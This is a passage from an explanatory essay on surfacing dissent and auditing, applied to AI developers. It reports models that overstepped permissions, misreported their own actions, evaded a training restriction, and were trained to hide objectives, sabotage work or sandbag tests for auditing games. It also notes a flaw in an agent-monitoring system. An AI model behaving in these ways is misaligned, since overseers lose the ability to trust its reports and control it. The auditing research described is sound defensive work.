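The need for such training is well documented. In 1994 the NTSB reviewed 37 major American airline accidents involving crew error and found that somebody had failed to monitor or challenge a mistake in 31 of them. The training's effectiveness is less certain. In 2006 Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of it and found that trainees generally liked it and often learned from it, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed and there was very little on accidents. Accidents are too rare for a study of one airline to show whether the training prevents them. On the ordinary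 flights that Dismukes and Berman describe, first officers caught far fewer of the other pilot's slips than captains did, even though their airlines had taught these skills for years.

### Letting anyone stop the work

Some organisations go further and let anyone halt a job. At Toyota, an assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation. Workers pull the cord often, so doing it doesn't seem like an accusation.

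Many oil and construction companies give everyone on site a similar power, called stop-work authority. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, when a pressure test gave a worrying result. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

Giving someone the authority to delay a shipment may not help if using it could get them into trouble. Suppose a delay would cost the pump firm $200,000 and shipping faulty pumps would cost it $10 million. The firm should delay whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 2%, because 2% of $10 million is $200,000. But if the technician expects a reprimand for a needless delay and no thanks for a justified one, she will probably wait until she is almost certain of a fault.

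At a 2% threshold, about 49 of every 50 stops would turn out to be unnecessary. If managers judge each stop by whether the person who called it was right, everyone will soon learn to keep quiet. Managers should instead ask whether she had a reasonable worry when she stopped the work, and thank her if she did.

### Written replies and a separate decider

An objection can also fail to reach the person who decides, as Thiokol's first recommendation did. A protocol can prevent this by allowing anyone who disagrees to write a short dissent and requiring that it go to the decision-maker, who must reply in writing before the release. The reply should address the evidence and include what would have changed the decision. An auditor can later compare the reply with what happened.

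Such replies can become a formality. If the same manager rejects 40 dissents in a row with the same two sentences, the auditor should suspect that nobody is reading the dissents. She would have to read some of them herself to check, because a high rejection rate could also mean that most were groundless.

The pump firm has to weigh the cost of a delay, and its production manager should be free to say what nine days would cost. But somebody without a bonus at stake should decide whether the evidence meets the standard the firm wrote in March. If a batch fails and the firm still wants to ship it, the chief executive can sign an exception in her own name.

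### Appointing a devil's advocate

A manager who worries that a meeting will agree too easily may ask somebody to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared such devil's advocates with real dissenters in experiments published in 2001. Small groups considered a problem while one person argued against the majority. The others sometimes believed this person meant it and sometimes knew he was playing a role.

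A real dissenter prompted the others to think of more and better solutions, while a devil's advocate tended to prompt further arguments for what they already believed. The real dissenter had more effect even when the group knew the devil's advocate held the view he was arguing for. Perhaps people feel they have done their duty by hearing an assigned objection, whereas sincere disagreement makes them wonder whether they have missed something.

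These experiments measured the ideas people came up with, and a group with more ideas may still make the wrong decision. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis did find that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation without any organised opposition. It seems sensible to ask people privately before the meeting whether they disagree, and to appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody does. Thiokol didn't need one, because Boisjoly and Thompson were in the room and already disagreed.

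### An AI model that felt slightly off

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery, so the company had no figure to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

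Like Boisjoly, the testers had a worry they couldn't quantify. OpenAI's measurements didn't cover it, and because people like flattery, users in the trial could easily have preferred the faulty model. It is usually reasonable to prefer measurements to a vague feeling, since testers have many such feelings and most probably come to nothing, but OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what felt off and building a test for it. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when it can't measure them precisely.

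### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In its tests, the model had sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission and given inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

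According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. A manager who wanted to launch could easily have excused the overstepping as a side effect of a more capable product, so OpenAI deserves some credit for not doing so.

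It is hard to say how much credit OpenAI deserves. It hasn't shown outsiders what standard it used or whether it set that standard before seeing the results. It was also under intense scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which made a bad release unusually risky. A similar decision made under less scrutiny would be a better test of its process.

Another incident that month shows that a company can receive a warning quickly and still be slow to act on it. On September 20, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Because an agent can do a lot in that time, OpenAI could have such alerts pause the run automatically and let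 people decide whether to restart it, so that nobody has to prove danger before the agent stops.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that relays this account from *The New York Times*. If the account is accurate, the warning reached the right people, but they were also responsible for the schedule.

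### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had campaigned for slower AI development. All three had raised concerns about designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor.

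The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. On September 1, a news site described a secret feature of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

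Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job", he adds in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

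OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

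The public evidence can't settle this. OpenAI has real secrets to protect, and no one can check what people said in messages that delete themselves. Employers also often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. But OpenAI could have given the researchers its reasons in writing without publishing them, and they say it didn't. The company had an earlier dispute of this kind in 2024, when it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak of what he described as a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

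The dismissals may silence other employees whichever account is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones (CNBC, 2026). He is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious ones will avoid outside evaluators altogether.

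The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the rules it writes will be a better test of whether it agrees. Anthropic has already done something similar for METR. It told its staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, so employees can check what is excluded before they speak.

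On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions, due November 13, including what the three had shared and why this justified firing them. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to break with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors. Those assessors will still depend on employees willing to tell them what is going wrong.

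### What the law protects

American law gives employees of AI companies little protection if they report a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they are government employees. Laws for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's goes further. California's SB 53 was written for frontier AI, but it protects safety disclosures only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

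Under that threshold, the employees who reportedly warned OpenAI about weak monitoring might have had no protection, because they could hardly have known how much damage an escaped agent would do. People who notice a fault early usually can't say how bad it will be, so if the law makes them wait until they can, most reports will come too late.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which he introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and companies could not force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and another senator proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley then tried to fast-track his own bill in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's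 *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Even under a good law, the employee has to show why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues stress how hard this is, since a company can nearly always name another reason. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, makes it easier for people who report fraud at public companies. The employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company, which holds most of the records, then has the heavier burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

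Grassley's bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers much. As introduced, it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can act on them, so a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR may not be protected. A developer and an evaluator could cover such conversations in their own agreement by listing what employees may discuss, naming an approved channel and promising that nobody will lose their job for a conversation within those terms.

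## Testing whether the audit would catch a fault

A route for dissent doesn't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. If the pump firm's technician reads the whole log and finds nothing wrong, the quality director still has to decide how much to trust her clean report. That depends on her detection rate, the share of existing faults she notices. If the log contains five faults, a technician who catches 75% of faults would miss all five and hand in a clean report about once in a thousand times (0.25^5), while one who catches 10% would hand in the same report 59% of the time (0.9^5).

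The firm can't work out the rate from her ordinary results, because it doesn't know what she missed. In Gujarat, the researchers solved this by having someone repeat the auditors' readings. The firm can also plant some faults and count how many she finds.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Programmers call this error seeding. Somebody plants n faults without telling the reviewer where they are. She finds k of them, along with r real faults, so her detection rate is about k ÷ n. If she finds real faults at the same rate, r is that fraction of R, the total number of real faults, and therefore

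R ≈ r ÷ (k ÷ n)

An auditor who finds 15 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of about 75%. If she also finds 30 real faults, the work originally contained about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real faults, so about 10 remain.

The five planted faults she missed are also still there. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, from Simon Fraser University, includes an exercise in which students count such leftovers. A team that finds 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones should expect 81 more real faults, plus the 27 planted ones it missed, for a total of 108 still in the program. Whoever plants faults has to keep an exact list and remove them all afterwards. At the pump firm, copying a few silent alarms from an old log into the new one would be safer than tampering with a pump that might reach a patient.

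Twenty planted faults also give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 15 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 51% to 91%. The number of real faults remaining could then be between 3 and 29.

### Planted faults that are too easy or too hard

The estimate works only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose someone in a hurry plants obvious faults, and the reviewer finds 75% of those but only 30% of the real ones. If she found 30 real faults, there were 100 and 70 remain, but the formula still gives 10. If the planted faults are too hard, the formula overestimates how many remain. If she finds 75% of the planted faults but 95% of the real ones, only about two real faults remain, and the formula still gives 10.

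*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test of this assumption. The experimenters took 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. Some planted errors were much harder to find than others, and the same was true of the programs' own errors. So it is possible to plant realistic errors, but planting them at random won't necessarily produce the right mixture of easy and hard ones.

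Andrews found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Small mechanical changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, came closer to real faults. An organisation could also reuse faults from its own past, although its records include only those that somebody found.

The selection of planted errors can also limit what the test measures. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted errors in AI-written research papers to see whether AI assistants help people find them. A model proposed 25 errors per paper and graded each as easy, medium or hard, and the researchers then removed those that reviewers could hardly have found in the time available. This was sensible for the experiment, but the resulting detection rate can't apply to errors that hard to find, which real papers may well contain.

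The number of planted faults also affects the result. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so a reviewer who meets a planted fault on every page may catch a much larger share than she does in an ordinary week. The firm would get a more realistic figure by planting a few faults over several months.

If nobody can plant a realistic fault, the real faults one reviewer finds can be used to test a second reviewer who repeats the review. But this fails if the two tend to miss the same faults. In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 faults, 12 of them in common. Each finds 80, and the second finds 72 of the first one's 80, an apparent detection rate of 90%. The formula then gives 80 ÷ 0.9, or about 89 faults in total. Since the two have found 88 between them, only one seems to remain, when there are actually 12.

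### LIGO's fake discovery

The LIGO physicists used a planted signal to test their whole organisation. They use detectors in Washington state and Louisiana to search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that spread from events such as colliding stars. In 2010 nobody had detected one directly, and a first detection was an obvious candidate for a Nobel prize.

The analysts had agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add fake signals to the data, or add none. A sealed envelope would hold the answer until the analysts finished their work. Everyone knew who the four people in the injection group were, according to an account by Nicola Twilley that Marquez reposts in *Certainty is a contact sport*. But the collaboration's spokeswoman said, "we didn't know what, when, or whether".

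On September 16, 2010, a strong signal appeared in LIGO's data. The scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute and alerted partner telescopes, which photographed the part of the sky it seemed to come from. They called the signal the Big Dog because that area was near the constellation Canis Major. According to LIGO's own account, the teams calculated that random noise would produce such a signal by chance about once in 7,000 years, and they looked for an instrument fault that could explain it but found none. They drafted a discovery paper, and participants writing in Nautilus recall agonising over whether the title should claim a discovery or only evidence. An independent committee checked the work, and the collaboration voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce.

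On March 14, 2011, the director opened the envelope in front of 300 people, with another 100 watching by video, and revealed that the Big Dog was a fake.

The analysts had found the right event at the right time, but two details in the envelope differed from their results. The envelope listed a neutron star and a black hole, where they had seen two black holes, and it gave a different position in the sky. Within hours they traced both differences to the injection team, which had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error at one detector. People who plant faults make mistakes too, so someone should check the planted fault before blaming the reviewer.

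One success with a strong signal is almost no evidence of how often LIGO would catch weak ones. The physicists used many simulated signals to measure that. But simulations could not show whether hundreds of people would follow their procedures when they thought a famous discovery was at stake. According to slides from a talk in the archive of LIGO (2017), the collaboration agreed for the first time on which standards to use and how to limit bias.

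Here the analysts could see the answer but didn't know whether it was real, whereas blind analysis hides the answer from them. According to the slides, this uncertainty gave everyone a reason to doubt what they were inclined to believe, whether they longed for a discovery or wanted to dismiss the signal as a fake and go back to bed.

The exercise took six months of work, which few organisations could spare. Learning the same lessons from a real signal, or announcing a false one, would still have been much worse.

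### Smuggling weapons past airport screeners

Undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. ABC News first reported the figure in 2015, and officials confirmed it to CNN. The failure rate was 96%, which bad luck can't explain, because with 70 tests the true rate for items like these would be somewhere between 88% and 99%.

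The 96% figure comes from testers who were not typical smugglers, so it does not show what share of the weapons people bring to airports get through. Good Morning America quotes a former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, telling Congress in 2013 that such testers are "super terrorists" who know exactly what the protocols are. They look for the weakest point in the system, which is useful for fixing it, but anyone estimating how many ordinary weapons get through would need to plant ordinary weapons.

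John Roth, the department's inspector general, blamed a combination of technology failures and human error (Roth (2016)), so the figure doesn't show that 96% of screeners were careless. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders don't know what the testers carried, how they hid it or how often screeners stop harmless passengers. There are good reasons for keeping much of this secret, but the secrecy leaves the public unable to judge the test.

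The result didn't surprise the TSA, whose own covert tests had already shown something similar, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. After the press reports, the homeland security secretary ordered major changes, including new procedures, and the TSA opened a training academy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the TSA also found deficiencies in its covert testing process that year.

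In 2017 the DHS Office of Inspector General tested 20 airports of different sizes. Its public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), reports weaknesses in both screeners and equipment but gives no failure rate. A source told ABC that the results were better than in 2015 (Good Morning America). But a lower failure rate would show better screening only if the 2017 tests were as hard as the 2015 tests.

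### Hiding a goal in an AI model

After auditing its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, Anthropic asked, "Did our audit catch everything?" An AI model may have a fault that appears only in rare situations, and nobody has a complete list of its faults to check the audit against. Researchers have therefore begun to hold auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a particular fault and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

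Samuel Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025. They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to establish a detection rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

Anthropic then had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the figure rose to 42%. Two kinds of tool were key to the agents' success: interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a search of its training data. An outsider who can only chat with a model has neither. Anthropic had also used this game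 while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations with test models and found seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A single game may happen to suit a particular tool, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some constantly flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

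An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Interpretability tools, which had been very important in the earlier game, helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

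The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If an auditor found six worrying behaviours in a new model, the first rate would imply that about 12 existed and the second about 27. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one for accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against trusting a tool that has worked on only one kind of planted fault.

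Giving the agent summaries from an earlier automated audit made it perform worse. It questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions were about the earlier audit's theories. A human reviewer who hears a colleague's opinion first can make the same mistake.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports much better results for a method that compares a model's internal workings with those of other models. The researchers planted three objectives, one of which was to promote an invented brand of mousse. In all six sets of tests, the method ranked the planted objective first among the features it found. But the researchers had deliberately chosen objectives that none of the comparison models shared. A fault from training data common to the whole industry might not stand out this way.

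### Testing the real audit

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does the equivalent job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

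The automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports and scores. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. An auditor who reads only the summary could miss a fault that the audit has already recorded, much as the pump firm overlooked the silent alarms in its own log.

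The test was fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage. Bowman also knew that he was playing a game, and three of his five models were saboteurs. He may have read more suspiciously than he would during a normal release, when he would expect to find nothing. Anthropic could check this by occasionally planting a saboteur in a real audit without telling the auditor.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors had to find models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The opposing team was free to make both the sandbagging models and the others confusing. In the first round, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three of the others. After they were allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

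Those false accusations would have gone unnoticed without the innocent models. An auditor who objects to everything will catch every planted fault, so a test also needs some clean work, and its results should include both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

### When the test is faulty

All of this assumes that whoever runs the test knows the right answer. But the answer keys for AI benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, are often wrong.

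| Benchmark | What reviewers checked | Problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | At least 59.4% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | All 350 problems | 42% |
| BIRD (database queries) | A random 200 of 1,534 problems | 34% |

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real software faults to fix, then runs tests on the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company became suspicious because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

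The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function whose name the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for repairs that nobody had asked for. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions, so solving them may indicate that a model has seen the answers.

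The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that were more likely to be faulty. But it amounts to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% were.

The problems had already been reviewed in 2024, when three experts independently checked each one. The word "Verified" refers to that review, and many users presumably saw no need to repeat it. The flaws were also harder to notice when models were weaker. The 82 flawed problems could account for only about a fifth of the 400 failures of a model that solves 20% of the problems, but for most of the roughly 96 failures of a model that solves 80.9%. The amount of work probably discouraged people as well, since having six engineers review 138 problems takes more than 800 separate reviews.

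OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew its endorsement after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It would have been better to review the tasks before recommending the benchmark.

### FrontierMath and the limits of a second look

Specialists wrote the FrontierMath problems, which can take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had checked the problems, Epoch released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350.

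Mathematicians had reviewed every one of Epoch's problems, and second reviews of a random sample had found errors in only about 1 in 20 (Epoch AI). If the true rate was already 42% and both figures used the same definition of an error, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. This estimate is rough because they may have used a narrower definition, but nobody had measured how many errors a second review would catch. Outsiders could do little to help because Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private to stop models from learning the answers. By 2026, models had become good enough at mathematics to do much of the checking.

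*SALUS* (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen problems from BIRD, a benchmark that asks models to turn ordinary questions into database queries. The maintainers' November 2025 update, which followed a manual review, had changed 21 of those 68 problems. If the 68 errors are treated as planted faults, the review caught about 31% of them.

Faulty benchmarks can badly distort people's view of what AI can do. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and blamed the question or the grading for 148 of them and the model for only four. On another set of physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the experts' corrections. For someone deciding whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, an answer key that understates its ability is more worrying than one that overstates it.

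Tests can also accept bad answers. Epoch points out that code can pass every SWE-bench test and still introduce a new bug. OpenAI's audit was much more likely to find tests that reject good answers, because it examined problems that its model often failed. To catch both kinds of error, a benchmark's maintainers could run the grader on correct answers written in several different ways and on answers they know to be wrong.

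The pump firm's March rule has the same gap. It requires the team to try a known good pump on the rig, which would expose a rig that fails good pumps but not one that passes bad ones. Somebody has to test a pump with its alarm disconnected to expose a rig that passes bad pumps.

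## Auditing an AI company and its models

An AI company's auditor first decides what to examine. If the pump firm's auditor tests one pump from the showroom, she learns only about that pump. A hospital also wants to know about next month's pumps, which depend on who supplies the buzzers, which software the factory installs and who can approve a late change. An AI company is harder to audit than a pump firm because it runs many versions of its models at once and keeps changing them.

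### What to examine

An auditor can correctly assess the part she examined and still be wrong about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, she may examine a developer's well-controlled public chatbot but miss a less restricted version that the developer's own staff use with access to company servers. If she tests only the model, she also misses parts of the product such as the filters that block dangerous answers and the tools the model can use. Strong filters may keep a model with a worrying ability from doing much harm, while a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm in a product that lets it carry out long chains of actions.

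Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may have trained a model without telling the auditor. And if a thief can copy the files that make up a model, the thief can run it without the public version's filters.

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors embedded in AI companies start with the developers' own use of their models. The auditors would check whether the company monitors its AI agents properly, what it allows the agents to do and whether the models behave as intended throughout their development. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the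 company. One of these could make the system misclassify agents' activity and probably overlook it. METR thought that nobody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have spotted this vulnerability, and no test of the public chatbot would have revealed it.

A customer may still learn a lot from a narrow audit, such as three weeks spent testing one model's hacking ability, provided the report lists what the auditors left out and nobody reads it as a verdict on the company.

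### What each kind of access can establish

Black-box access, the most basic form, lets an auditor send a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets her see some of the numbers inside the model and train it further on her own examples. White-box access lets her see and change everything inside it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access mainly helps auditors find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000). With grey-box access, she can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. She can then calculate how likely the dangerous answer is by multiplying the probabilities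 of its words, but only if she knows which answer to look for.

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model can do something, if it does it during the test | That the model can't do something, because a better question might have succeeded |
| Some internals and further training | How likely a rare answer is, and which abilities lie behind trained refusals | How the company uses the model |
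| All internals | Signs of abilities or goals that never appear in the answers | That the auditor has found and understood every such sign |
| Documents | What the company decided and promised | Whether staff followed it |
| Logs | What people and systems did | Anything the system didn't record or somebody altered |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions in practice | Facts that staff don't know or are afraid to mention |

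In the tests with planted behaviours, tools that examined a model's internals did worse overall than the best ways of questioning it, so white-box access doesn't guarantee better results. White-box access does give auditors more methods to try, which is probably worth the effort for a model much more capable than its predecessors and excessive for a minor update.

Auditors learn most when they can compare one kind of evidence with another. A release form may list two reviewers for the test results, while the log shows that only one of them opened the file. An interview might then reveal that the other reviewer signs whatever the first has signed. Brundage and colleagues think that AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds a record without a good reason.

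Some audits don't need the developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that were done without the company's involvement. But developers decide what outsiders can see of their unreleased models and internal practices.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a minimum standard for evaluations called AEF-1, which several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily. It requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and pay that doesn't depend on the findings. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. An evaluator can also follow the standard by disclosing that conditions fell short, as SecureBio did after its four days with Astra. Readers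 can then judge how thorough the work could have been, though disclosure doesn't give the evaluator more time.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude at a very high level of assurance that a company is dangerously careless.

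| Level | What the auditors do | What they still can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, mostly through queries, and rely heavily on what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months examining several systems, repeat some of the company's own tests, read internal records and interview staff | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
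| AAL-3, high | Work with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitor continuously with several independent teams, verify the hardware and make surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of deception |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They said the top two levels were not yet feasible, partly because nobody has reliable tools for proving how a company used all its computing power. AAL-4 resembles arms control inspections, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

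They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. Even the highest figure is small compared with what a leading developer spends on computing, so a shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic this autumn seems closest to AAL-2, since METR's staff can read Anthropic's internal material and talk to its employees. It falls short of AAL-3, which requires authority to examine any part of the company.

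The levels are only a proposal, and an evaluator could claim a higher one than its work supports. A reader can guard against this by asking which statements the auditors checked themselves and which they took from the company.

### Taking the developer's word

Even an auditor with extensive access has to take some facts on trust. For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR obtained OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about things METR couldn't observe itself. For example, a low score might be misleading if training had suppressed an ability without removing it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the list an "assurance checklist" and reports that the answers increased METR's confidence in its results. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the published evaluation left out the checklist's exact wording after OpenAI's review, but that no redaction affected METR's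 conclusions.

METR was more open about its next evaluation of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November. METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances, including that:

- nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
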